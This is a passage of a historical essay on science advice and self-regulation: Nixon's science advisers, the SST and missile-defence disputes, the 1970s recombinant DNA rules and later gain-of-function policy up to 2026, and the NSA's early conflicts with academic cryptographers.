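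Von Hippel recounts that members of Congress were ready to listen because suburban voters were objecting to nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. Nixon moved the sites away from the cities in March 1969 and renamed the system Safeguard. Several former science advisers then testified against it in the Senate. Some serving advisers wanted to testify too, and asked Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, whether they had to resign first. According to Garwin, DuBridge asked Nixon and reported that they should stay, because Congress ought to have their personal views. The Senate approved the first two sites only after Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie.

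Officials also used confidential advice to support the system. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told Congress that an expert committee had found that the equipment would do its job. Sidney Drell, a physicist on the committee, replied that it had not made the recommendations Foster attributed to it.

### The supersonic transport

Kennedy had started a federal programme in 1963 to build a supersonic airliner, the SST, to compete with the British-French Concorde. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent* (1974) by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, describes the programme's decline. Kennedy's proposal set a weight of 350,000 pounds, but by 1969 Boeing's design weighed 750,000. A heavier aircraft makes a louder sonic boom, the shock wave that people hear along the whole supersonic route. Kennedy's officials had compared a boom of 2.5 pounds per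 square foot to thunder or an explosion at close range, and the boom was now expected to reach 3.5 during acceleration. In 1964 the government had exposed Oklahoma City to much weaker booms, eight times a day for five months, and more than 15,000 people complained.

Nixon ordered two reviews of the project when he took office. A committee of senior officials was very critical of it. A panel of outside experts led by Garwin recommended in March 1969 that the government cancel the development contracts and withdraw its support. DuBridge also thought the project was a bad idea. In September Nixon decided to continue, saying that he wanted the country to go on leading the world in air transport. He kept Garwin's report secret. DuBridge then changed his position, saying "I am a soldier" when a congressman asked him about it.

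DuBridge had mentioned the Garwin Report in public, so congressional committees invited Garwin to testify in 1970. Garwin did not release the report, but he told them that the Federal Aviation Administration had relaxed its specifications each time Boeing missed them. He also said that one SST taking off would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets. The SST's expected noise was 125 decibels on a scale for aircraft, and the limit for new subsonic jets was 108. Sound power increases tenfold with every 10 decibels, so the 17-decibel difference is a factor of about 50. The Transportation Department disputed the comparison, but its own technical witnesses agreed with Garwin.

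The House passed the SST's funding by only four votes in May 1970. The Senate rejected it in December by 52 to 41, and Congress ended the programme in March 1971. Garwin helped defeat it. One campaigner said a 90-minute talk with him was the main reason a senator voted against the aircraft. But the most effective scientist in the campaign was probably William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist who had never advised anyone on the SST. He ran a league of some 4,000 members from his home and used only public information. Many members of Congress turned against the aircraft because they preferred to spend the money on other things.

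### Soucie v. David

Representative Henry Reuss spent months asking for the Garwin Report. DuBridge refused and wrote that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical". In 1970 Gary Soucie of Friends of the Earth and an official of the Sierra Club sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The trial judge dismissed the case because he regarded the Office of Science and Technology as part of the president's staff, which the act did not cover.

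An appeals court reversed the trial judge on 13 April 1971. *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr* (Bazelon, 1971) held that the office was an agency because Congress had given it the separate job of evaluating federal programmes. Its reports were therefore agency records that anyone could request. The act let agencies withhold advice and opinions, but they could withhold facts only if the two were "inextricably intertwined". The court told the trial judge to read the report privately, remove whatever the law protected and release the rest.

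That never happened, because DuBridge's successor, Edward David, released the whole report on 17 August. Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report release moots Soucie v. David* (1971) reprints his letter, in which he said he wanted to dispel the impression that the government was hiding facts. He added that other reviews had favoured continuing the SST, which was true of some, including advice from airlines, but not of the officials' own review. Congress had cancelled the SST five months earlier, so the lawsuit set a precedent but came too late to affect the debate.

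### The abolition

In autumn 1972, PSAC's members met to discuss how to improve their relations with the president and learned that they had been dismissed. Stever (2002), in *Tumult*, recalls arriving late and meeting the physicist Luis Alvarez on his way out. "We've been fired," Alvarez said. David resigned in January. On 26 January 1973 Nixon announced a reorganization that also abolished the Office of Science and Technology. Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation, took over its civilian work and reported to the president through the treasury secretary. The National Security Council and the Defense Department took over its military work, so the Pentagon became partly responsible for checking its own proposals.

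Congress had 60 days to object and did nothing. One member told Stever he guessed that the president could organize his White House "any way he wants".

Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels* reports that William Baker of Bell Laboratories said at the official press conference that the office had been so successful that government agencies could now coordinate their own research. Officials did not mention dissent, but the Federation of American Scientists said PSAC's scientists had to go because they had been "calling the shots as they see them." A former PSAC member thought the new arrangement might work better because the treasury secretary had more power over civilian research.

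Stever accepts that public opposition to missile defence and the SST was an immediate reason for the abolition, but he thinks that explanation alone is too simple. The National Security Council had built up its own staff under Kennedy and taken over the military questions that had earned PSAC its reputation. The science office was left with subjects such as pollution and food, where technical analysis could settle less. Johnson had also lost confidence in the scientists during the Vietnam War. *Scientific Advice for the Reagan Administration* (1981), a memo in the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, puts more of the blame on the scientists, accusing them of siding with the Democrats in 1960 and lobbying for research money. Garwin denies the lobbying and says the committee mostly avoided the subject of research funding because of the conflict of interest.

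### Whether Garwin should have testified

Wiesner thought an adviser's freedom to oppose the president publicly depended on the adviser's job. In The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors*, a conversation from 1971, he said that a full-time assistant who wanted to fight the president should quit. He thought part-time committee members owed the president less and did not want them silenced, but people in government still considered it "bad taste" for them to join a public debate and had criticized Garwin for doing so.

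The practical case for silence is that a president who expects to hear his advisers' objections again in a Senate hearing will show them less or appoint people who agree with him. That harms later advisers, including those who would have kept quiet. Limiting testimony to public facts only partly solves this problem, because Congress listened to Garwin partly for his inside experience. Judge Malcolm Wilkey made a related point in a concurring opinion in the Soucie case, writing that officials need frank private advice and that the president, not his staff, answers to the voters for the decision.

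*The Advisor's Dilemma*, another chapter by Primack and von Hippel, rejects the comparison of a president's adviser to a lawyer who must protect a client. It argues that the adviser is supposed to serve the country, and that Congress cannot check the president if nearly all the experts advise him and keep quiet. It also argues that advisers who stay silent to preserve their influence usually overestimate how much they will have later. One leader of a secret 1966 study that found the bombing of North Vietnam ineffective resigned all his advisory posts after the bombing continued. "I was a dupe," he said. Primack and von Hippel knew of no adviser who had sought publicity for an unfounded concern, but they were campaigning for more openness and chose which cases to study.

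The evidence suggests that silence would not have saved the committee, although critics of public dissent can point to the abolition itself. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote "We must get PSAC out of strategy" on a memo from an aide, and Garwin presents this as Kissinger's reaction to the panel's secret reports on missile defence. Nixon also abolished David's office, even though David had been loyal in public. David had campaigned for the SST and persuaded 34 prominent scientists and engineers to sign a statement supporting it.

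Private advice continued for a time after the public testimony. In November 1969, months after the missile defence hearings, Nixon renounced biological weapons. A PSAC panel had studied them at Kissinger's request, and when it asked whether the decision covered toxins, Nixon renounced those too. Garwin says the panel's work was only a small part of what went into the decision.

Garwin's conduct seems defensible. Congress had invited him, he kept the report confidential, and other engineers could check his figures. Nixon had agreed, at least on missile defence, that committee members could give Congress their personal views. An adviser in Garwin's position should still expect some officials not to honour such permission in practice.

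### What Congress restored

On 29 August 1974, three weeks after Gerald Ford replaced Nixon, the National Academy of Sciences asked the White House to restore proper scientific advice, in a letter now held at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Ford was willing, but aides from Nixon's staff delayed the plan, and the Senate wanted an office that Congress could influence more. One Senate bill would have let the science adviser set research budgets and required the president to explain any disagreement.

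On 11 May 1976, Ford signed a milder law that created the Office of Science and Technology Policy, whose director needs the Senate's approval. A president cannot close this office alone, although he can leave the director's post empty or ignore the director. Congress did not bring back PSAC. In the late 1980s, The Scientist's *Mr. President, What About...?* reported that Lewis Branscomb of Harvard was still asking for an updated version of PSAC.

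### Later closures

Congress closed an advisory body of its own, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. It had founded the office in 1972, partly so that members would not have to rely on the executive branch's experts. After Republicans won both houses in 1994, they cut off the office's budget of about $22 million a year, and it shut on 29 September. They said they were saving money and that other bodies could do the same work, and some complained that its reports arrived too late to use. No court ruled on the closure, since Congress may decline to fund its own offices. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office by funding it again.

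Officials can also keep a panel and replace its members. After George W. Bush took office in 2001, his administration dismissed the whole board, chaired by Garwin, that advised the State Department on the technical side of arms control, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed*.

The second Trump administration dismissed expert advisers on a much larger scale in 2025. On 20 January the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including those on a board that was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. The department said it was eliminating a misuse of resources. A week later the Environmental Protection Agency dismissed its two main scientific panels and accused the previous administration of politicizing them. On 9 June the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members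 of the committee that recommends vaccines, citing conflicts of interest and the need to restore public trust.

Medical societies sued over Kennedy's vaccine policy. In March 2026 a federal judge in Boston provisionally suspended the appointments of 13 of the new committee members, finding that Kennedy had probably broken a 1972 law that requires advisory committees to be balanced. The ruling did not reinstate the people he had dismissed.

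## Recombinant DNA and the rules biologists wrote for themselves

The members of the President's Science Advisory Committee depended on a president who could dismiss them. In July 1974, eighteen months after Nixon abolished the committee, eleven American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop some of their experiments until somebody had assessed the dangers. No official had told them to. Over the next two years biologists drafted safety rules for joining DNA from different species, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of their research, made the rules a condition of its grants. In 1977 Congress came close to replacing this arrangement with a law, but biologists persuaded it not to.

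### Tumour-virus DNA in a gut bacterium

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different sources, often different species. To make it, a biologist uses a bacterial enzyme that cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. Many of these enzymes leave a short single strand at each cut end. Two pieces cut by the same enzyme have matching ends, so they pair up in a test tube, and a second enzyme seals the join. One piece is the vector, often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its chromosome. The biologist puts the combined ring back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene whenever it divides.

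Stanley Cohen of Stanford helped invent the method. In *The Manipulation of Genes*, he describes moving genes into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, first from an unrelated bacterium, *Staphylococcus aureus*, and then from a toad. The staphylococcus genes still worked in their new host.

The alarm began with a slightly earlier experiment by Paul Berg, also at Stanford. He had joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, colleagues persuaded him to stop because the altered bacteria might escape.

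*E. coli* lives in the human gut, and laboratory workers sometimes swallow a little of what they handle. Biologists feared that the altered bacteria would survive there, or pass the plasmid to the bacteria already there, and spread from person to person. The viral genes might then get into human cells and cause cancer, though every step was uncertain. Maxine Singer, a biochemist at NIH, pointed out that early polio vaccines had exposed millions of people to SV40 by mistake. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) reported no sign that the virus had harmed them. But nobody had put its genes into a bacterium that could multiply inside people.

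### The pause of 1974

In June 1973, most of the scientists at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, an annual meeting in New Hampshire, voted to raise the problem with the National Academy of Sciences. The chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote that biologists might eventually create viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". They asked for a committee to study the risk and recommend guidelines if necessary.

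Berg chaired the Academy's committee, which included Cohen and his co-inventor Herbert Boyer, whose own experiments it would restrict. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), the committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The committee also advised caution with ordinary animal DNA, which might contain hidden viral sequences, and asked NIH to set up an advisory committee. It admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

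Time's *Doomsday* found no precedent for the biologists' pause since 1939, when Leo Szilard tried and failed to halt publication on fission. The biologists' pause held, although many scientists protested, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The biologists asked for much less than Szilard had. They wanted to postpone a few kinds of experiment for some months, with everyone free to publish the rest, and no war made delay frightening. Few laboratories had the necessary enzymes and skills, and a scientist who broke the pause could not have published the result without revealing the violation. These conditions matter to anyone who cites the episode, as AI researchers calling for a pause sometimes do.

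### Asilomar

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast in February 1975. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) lists 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 members of the press and 4 lawyers among them. Some famous biologists wanted no formal rules. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist and Nobel laureate, worried that any guidelines would become law. On the last evening the lawyers described what a court might do to a laboratory whose organisms made somebody ill, and this seems to have helped the organisers get agreement.

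The participants agreed that most of the work should resume with suitable safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out the main principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and deferred the riskiest: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make something harmful. The participants expected to start with strict rules and relax them as they learned more.

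NIH's new advisory committee held its first meeting in San Francisco immediately afterwards. Thirteen of the 14 members Singer lists were scientists or physicians, and the other was a professor of public affairs. The committee worked through three drafts, and most of the critics who wrote in about the second thought it too lax. On 23 June 1976 NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, issued the final guidelines, which NIH (1976) described as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines applied to NIH's own laboratories and to its grantees and contractors.

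### The containment scheme

The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier so that one would still work if the other failed. Physical containment, which had four levels, kept organisms inside the laboratory.

- P1 was ordinary good practice in microbiology, with lab coats, prompt disinfection, and no eating or smoking at the bench.
- P2 added limited access and safety cabinets for steps that spray fine droplets into the air.
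- P3 also needed lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air flowed in and not out.
- P4 was an isolated facility with airlocks, showers and treated air and waste, of the kind built for the most dangerous diseases.

Biological containment relied on organisms that would die if they escaped. Most experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades and rarely settles in a healthy gut. But it can survive passing through the gut and might transfer a plasmid on the way. At the lowest level, EK1, biologists used K-12 with plasmids that could not transfer themselves. An EK2 system needed further mutations, so that the foreign DNA had less than a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside special laboratory conditions. An EK3 system was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

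Roy Curtiss, a member of the NIH committee, built the first bacterium to qualify for EK2, a strain called χ1776. It needed a nutrient that the gut does not supply, and bile salts killed it.

For "shotgun" experiments, which insert a mixture of all of an organism's DNA fragments into *E. coli*, the rules set the containment level according to the source of the foreign DNA.

| Source of the DNA | Containment required |
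|---|---|
| Humans and other primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

DNA from close relatives of humans was more likely to carry a virus that infects people or a gene that would work in human cells. A shotgun experiment was riskier than one on a known gene because nobody knew what was in the mixture. Biologists who first purified a harmless fragment to 99 percent purity could lower either the physical or the biological containment by one step.

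NIH banned some experiments even in a P4 laboratory, including work with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens and with genes for potent toxins such as botulinum. It also banned any deliberate release of a recombinant organism into the environment. It kept the 10-litre limit for DNA known to make harmful products, but its committee could grant exceptions.

### Berg's experiment under the rules

In January 1977, a biologist with an NIH grant would have been allowed to carry out the SV40 experiment that Berg gave up. The ban covered DNA from tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as moderate risk, such as feline leukaemia virus, but the institute rated SV40 as low risk.

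DNA from an animal virus required P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval, so the biologist needed one of the country's few P4 laboratories. The biologist could use χ1776 as the host, with either of two approved plasmids. In the grant application, the biologist had to estimate the hazard and describe the containment. A biohazards committee at the biologist's institution certified the facilities, and NIH's reviewers judged the risk for themselves. If they disagreed with the applicant, the question could go to the advisory committee.

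Once the biologist had cloned separate pieces of the virus, the rules allowed lower containment for some of them. A piece containing only the virus's "late" genes, which NIH considered harmless, could move to P3 with EK2 after tests. The genes suspected of causing tumours had to stay in P4. The Asilomar participants would from the start have allowed the whole experiment in a moderate-risk laboratory with a weakened host, roughly P3 with EK2. The requirement to begin in P4 mattered a great deal to tumour-virus researchers, because most universities could build a P3 laboratory but not a P4 one.

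### The Cambridge review board

Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in an old biology building in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own scientists objected. George Wald, a Nobel laureate, and the biologist Ruth Hubbard took their case to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been quarrelling with the university for years. The city council held a hearing the day NIH issued its guidelines. On 7 July 1976 the council asked for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work in the city, which it later extended. Harvard's scientists had no united opinion to offer the councillors, and politicians took over the decision, much as Haas's theory would predict.

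The council then appointed eight residents to a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a nurse who was also a nun, a physician, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil, but nobody who worked on recombinant DNA. They met twice a week through the autumn and had scientists from both sides question each other in front of them. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with additions such as tighter checks on bacterial strains and a citywide biohazards committee. In February the council enacted most of these recommendations in an ordinance that also covered privately funded laboratories, which the NIH guidelines did not.

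Many biologists had dreaded the board, but its members learned the subject well enough to reach a conclusion close to the experts' own. The halt delayed Harvard by about seven months. The ordinance did not drive research away. The biotechnology company Biogen set up in Cambridge a few years later, and the city became one of the industry's main centres.

### The bills of 1977

Other towns and states began to consider their own rules, and members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978. Biologists most feared Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, which would have moved control from NIH to a new national commission with a non-scientist majority, covered companies as well as universities, and let local governments set stricter rules. Representative Paul Rogers proposed a milder bill that would have left control with the health department and limited local rules.

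At first many biologists accepted that some law was coming and mainly hoped it would override local ordinances. Then they organised against it, with Harlyn Halvorson, president of the American Society for Microbiology, coordinating scientific societies and universities. In June, 137 scientists at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, where attendees had raised the alarm in 1973, signed a letter warning Congress that heavy regulation would do more harm than good. Lobbyists also told members of Congress that the United States could lose its lead in a valuable new industry.

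They also had new evidence. Curtiss had been among the more cautious members of NIH's committee, but his work on K-12 convinced him that the strain was very unlikely to cause disease, and he said so in an open letter in April 1977. In June, specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and their chairman reported to Fredrickson that they agreed K-12 could not become an epidemic pathogen. In September, Cohen circulated experimental results suggesting that *E. coli* could join foreign DNA to its own inside the cell, so such combinations might already have occurred in nature. Kennedy dropped his bill that month, and none of the others passed.

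The evidence was good but narrower than the lobbyists implied. Some Falmouth attendees complained that the meeting had not agreed on whether K-12 could pass its new genes to hardier bacteria, which was a large part of the original fear. Cohen's experiment also used conditions that favoured the result. Congress probably made the right decision, but it did so before anyone had tested the feared accident directly.

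### How the rules relaxed

Biologists already had a general reason to expect recombinant bacteria to die out, because a bacterium that makes a useless foreign protein grows more slowly than its neighbours. In its 1976 environmental statement, NIH gave an example in which altered bacteria begin as 90 percent of a population and grow 10 percent more slowly than the natural kind. They fall to one in a million after 207 generations, or eight to nine days at one generation an hour. The argument fails if the foreign gene helps the bacterium, as a gene for antibiotic resistance would in a patient taking that antibiotic. This is why experiments with such resistance genes remained among the most restricted.

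Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH ran the direct test. In a P4 laboratory, they put DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. Their results, published in 1979, showed that mice that ate the living bacteria did not become infected, although a small dose of the ordinary virus infects mice easily. Critics replied that some forms of the recombinant DNA did infect mice when injected, but even those forms were much less infectious than the virus.

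NIH had begun to loosen the guidelines by then. The first big revision, in December 1978, exempted a large share of experiments, and by the early 1980s biologists could do most work with K-12 at the lowest containment level. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, approved that revision only on condition that NIH enlarge its committee and add more members from outside science. Kennedy had wanted outsiders in charge, but biologists accepted an arrangement that gave outsiders a minority of the seats.

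Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had "overestimated the risks", but that prudence was sensible because they had no data. According to AI Impacts, he recalled in 2015 that the members of his committee had privately thought the experiments carried little or no risk. They had asked for the pause because none of them could say the risk was zero.

### Why biologists kept control

An accident would probably have ended the arrangement. If doctors had traced a technician's illness to recombinant bacteria in 1977, Kennedy's bill would very likely have passed, whatever biologists had agreed at Asilomar. But the absence of an accident does not explain why NIH oversaw the research in the first place.

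NIH both funded and regulated the research, so it could impose rules without a new law and enforce them by withdrawing money. It withdrew money from Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the approvals he needed. Members of Congress who disliked Kennedy's bill could point to a system that was already working. The weakness was that NIH was policing research it existed to promote. Having one agency fund and regulate research also doesn't always protect scientists. The Atomic Energy Commission did both, and it revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance.

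The military's lack of interest helps explain the difference between the two agencies. Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the American armed forces had little reason to want the new technique classified. Singer notes that the Defense Department simply applied NIH's guidelines to its own grantees. Biologists needed no security clearance to argue about the hazards in newspapers and at council meetings.

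Early restraint helped less than scientists often suppose. Berg told the public in his letter that the research might be dangerous, and Vellucci and Kennedy believed him. Without the letter, there might have been no bills to fight. But the biologists had detailed rules ready when politicians got involved, and one of Cross's conditions for influence is joining a debate before others have set its terms. A community that had denied the risk until a newspaper exposed it would have fared much worse in Congress.

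### What Asilomar left out

Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher of science who had served on the Cambridge board, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that the biologists had turned a broad social question into a technical question about containment that only they could answer. Susan Wright, a historian of science, extended this argument in *Molecular Politics* (1994). She held that scientists narrowed the problem again at meetings such as Falmouth, where they asked whether K-12 could start an epidemic and gave less attention to other hazards. She also argued that commercial pressure sped up the relaxation of the rules.

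The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Berg later defended this partly by saying that they had only a few days. That is a fair defence of the meeting, since 150 people could barely agree on laboratory safety in that time, but it applies less to the following years, when NIH's committee had time to discuss both subjects.

Of Asilomar's omissions, leaving out weapons looks worst in hindsight. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and sent biologists to Asilomar, while its leaders were building a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make germs such as plague resistant to antibiotics. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, scientists such as Yuri Ovchinnikov of the Academy of Sciences won military money partly to rebuild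 the molecular biology that Lysenko had wrecked. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. A session on weapons at Asilomar might have prompted Western biologists to ask sooner how anyone would verify the treaty, though it would not have exposed the programme, because the Soviet delegates could not have spoken about it.

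Industry escaped the original guidelines because NIH had no grants to withdraw from companies. The guidelines bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The Asilomar participants had mentioned large-scale industrial use as a possible long-term problem but left it for later. Boyer had co-founded the company Genentech two months before NIH issued the guidelines. Companies generally said that they followed the rules voluntarily, and no known disaster suggests otherwise, but outsiders had few ways to check.

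Britain handled both problems differently. Its Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group included trade unionists and other lay members from the start, and from 1978 the law required companies as well as universities to notify the authorities of their work. British molecular biology kept doing well, so the American lobbyists' warning that a law would cripple research was exaggerated.

### From gene therapy to the 2025 order

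The NIH committee's later work was mostly on gene therapy, which puts new genes into patients. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) proposed abolishing the committee and leaving approval to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had legal authority over the treatments. After objections, NIH kept the committee, which discussed novel trials in public for two more decades. In 2019 NIH ended its own review of individual protocols, saying it duplicated the FDA's, and it renamed the committee and broadened its advisory role. The FDA still protects patients, but it assesses trials largely in confidence.

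About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. This time the programme included biological weapons, AI and "mirror life", hypothetical microbes that would be built from mirror images of normal biological molecules and that immune systems might not recognise. The participants issued appeals, but they had much less power than their predecessors. In 1975 a few dozen laboratories in friendly countries did the relevant work, and one agency funded much of it.

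Ten weeks later, on 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an order against "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), accuses the Biden administration of allowing such work with too little oversight. A stricter policy from 2024 was due to take effect the next day. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI, a group that works to prevent biological attacks, welcomed parts of the order but warned that it threatened research the country needs for its own defence.

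The replacement policy was released on 28 July 2026 (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*), almost eleven months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) ends federal funding for work that could have serious consequences for society and produces any of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms. A single federal body that includes biologists and experts in law enforcement and national security must first review any project that might produce such a result. Researchers who find that their work may meet the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to report it, they and their institutions can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

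As in 1976, the scientist makes the first judgement of risk, a local committee checks it, and the government enforces the rules through grants. But NIH and its scientific advisers could relax the old rules themselves, whereas the Executive Office of the President must now approve every agency's plans. A White House that wants to control biologists can therefore use the same grant funding that once let them govern themselves.

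Nobody has proved that a laboratory accident caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and many scientists think the virus came from animals. But the suspicion of an accident was enough to change who controls the research. This supports the view that a clean record had protected biologists in the 1970s.

A ban on making pathogens more dangerous is easy to defend, and it applies equally to researchers who agree with the government, but the vague definition is harder to justify. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, quotes the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, said it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology, which had led the lobbying in 1977,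 objected again. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the society's warning that the policy would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks.

The policy gave agencies until mid-October 2026 to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance, and gave institutions until mid-January 2027 to form their local committees. The suspensions under the 2025 order continue until the guidance and review system are in place. They cover 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease.

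NIH is also preparing to retire the guidelines it first issued in 1976. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes a policy for all biohazards, including unmodified natural pathogens, with less paperwork for low-risk work. The policy would cover every relevant experiment at any institution that takes NIH money, even if NIH doesn't fund the experiment. Companies that take no federal money would fall outside both new policies, although older laws on listed pathogens still apply to them. The White House has asked a working group to look at privately funded research, and concedes that a complete ban would need an act of Congress.

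## Cryptographers and the National Security Agency, 1977 to 2026

In the 1970s, American biologists negotiated with an agency that wanted their research to succeed, while cryptographers faced the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and it would have preferred that outsiders not publish on either subject. Its officials relied on patent law and grant money until 1981, when they settled for an arrangement in which researchers voluntarily showed the agency papers before publication. In December 2026, after AI models had found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet, Reuters reported that the agency was considering much stronger measures.

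### The end of a near monopoly

Until the mid-1970s, almost everyone who knew modern cryptography well worked for a government. Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, a number that locks and unlocks the text, and somebody had to carry it between them. Most businesses could not afford the couriers that armies and embassies used, so they had little use for cryptography.

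In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone might be tapping. The strangers start with two public numbers, say 23 and 5. The first picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to that power, and divides by 23, which leaves a remainder of 8. The second does the same with a secret 15 and gets 19. They exchange the 8 and the 19 openly. The first then raises 19 to the power 6, and the second raises 8 to the power 15. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 2, which is their key. An eavesdropper could find secrets this small by trial and error, but nobody outside government knew a practical way to find them when the numbers were hundreds of digits long.

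The following year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a system in which people publish one key for locking messages and keep another private for opening them. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British partner, had found both ideas a few years earlier, but Britain kept them secret until 1997. The agencies still knew far more than the academics, but they could no longer control who learned the subject.

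The NSA had reason to worry that a foreign ministry might read the new papers and adopt a cipher the agency could not break, or discover that its current one was weak. But banks and computer networks were going to need good encryption, and they could hardly buy it from an agency that kept its methods secret.

### A letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, whose conferences and journals carried much of the new work on cryptography. He warned that cryptography was on the government's munitions list, so authors who sent papers abroad without a licence might be breaking arms-export law. Meyer wrote as a private member, but reporters soon found out he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate inquiry agreed.

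The society left authors to take their own legal advice. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that the university would defend him if the government prosecuted, but was less sure that it could protect students. So at a conference at Cornell University that October, Hellman presented the papers of two students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, while they stood beside him. The letter had no official authority, but it led MIT to stop mailing out the RSA paper for several months. Thousands of readers of *Scientific American* had asked for copies, and MIT resumed sending them in December.

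Meyer's reading of the regulations was fair, but the government's own lawyers doubted that the regulations were constitutional. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the president's science adviser that officials could not use them to require private scientists to get a licence before publishing their ideas. That would be a prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication, which American courts tolerate less than punishment afterwards. The department did not publicise this opinion, and most researchers heard of it only when a House subcommittee held hearings in 1980.

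Patent law gave the agency clearer legal authority. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can forbid inventors to disclose their inventions if a defence agency says that publication would harm national security. In April 1978 the office sent such orders to two sets of applicants at the NSA's request. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had designed a cheap voice scrambler for radios, and George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had designed an encryption device. They faced up to two years in prison if they talked about their work.

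Werner Baum, the chancellor of Davida's university, protested publicly, and the government lifted the order on Davida's invention in June. Nicolai's group were private inventors with no university to complain for them. They went to the press and to their senator, and the government lifted their order in October. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, later blamed the Davida order on a bureaucratic mistake.

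The government could impose these orders only on people who applied for a patent, and sometimes the orders came too late. In January 1987 the Army had one imposed on Shamir and two Israeli colleagues, who had found a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it. The three had already lectured on the method in several countries. The government withdrew the order within days, and cryptographers credited the NSA with the reversal. By then parts of the agency evidently saw some use in open research.

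### Grants and the voluntary review

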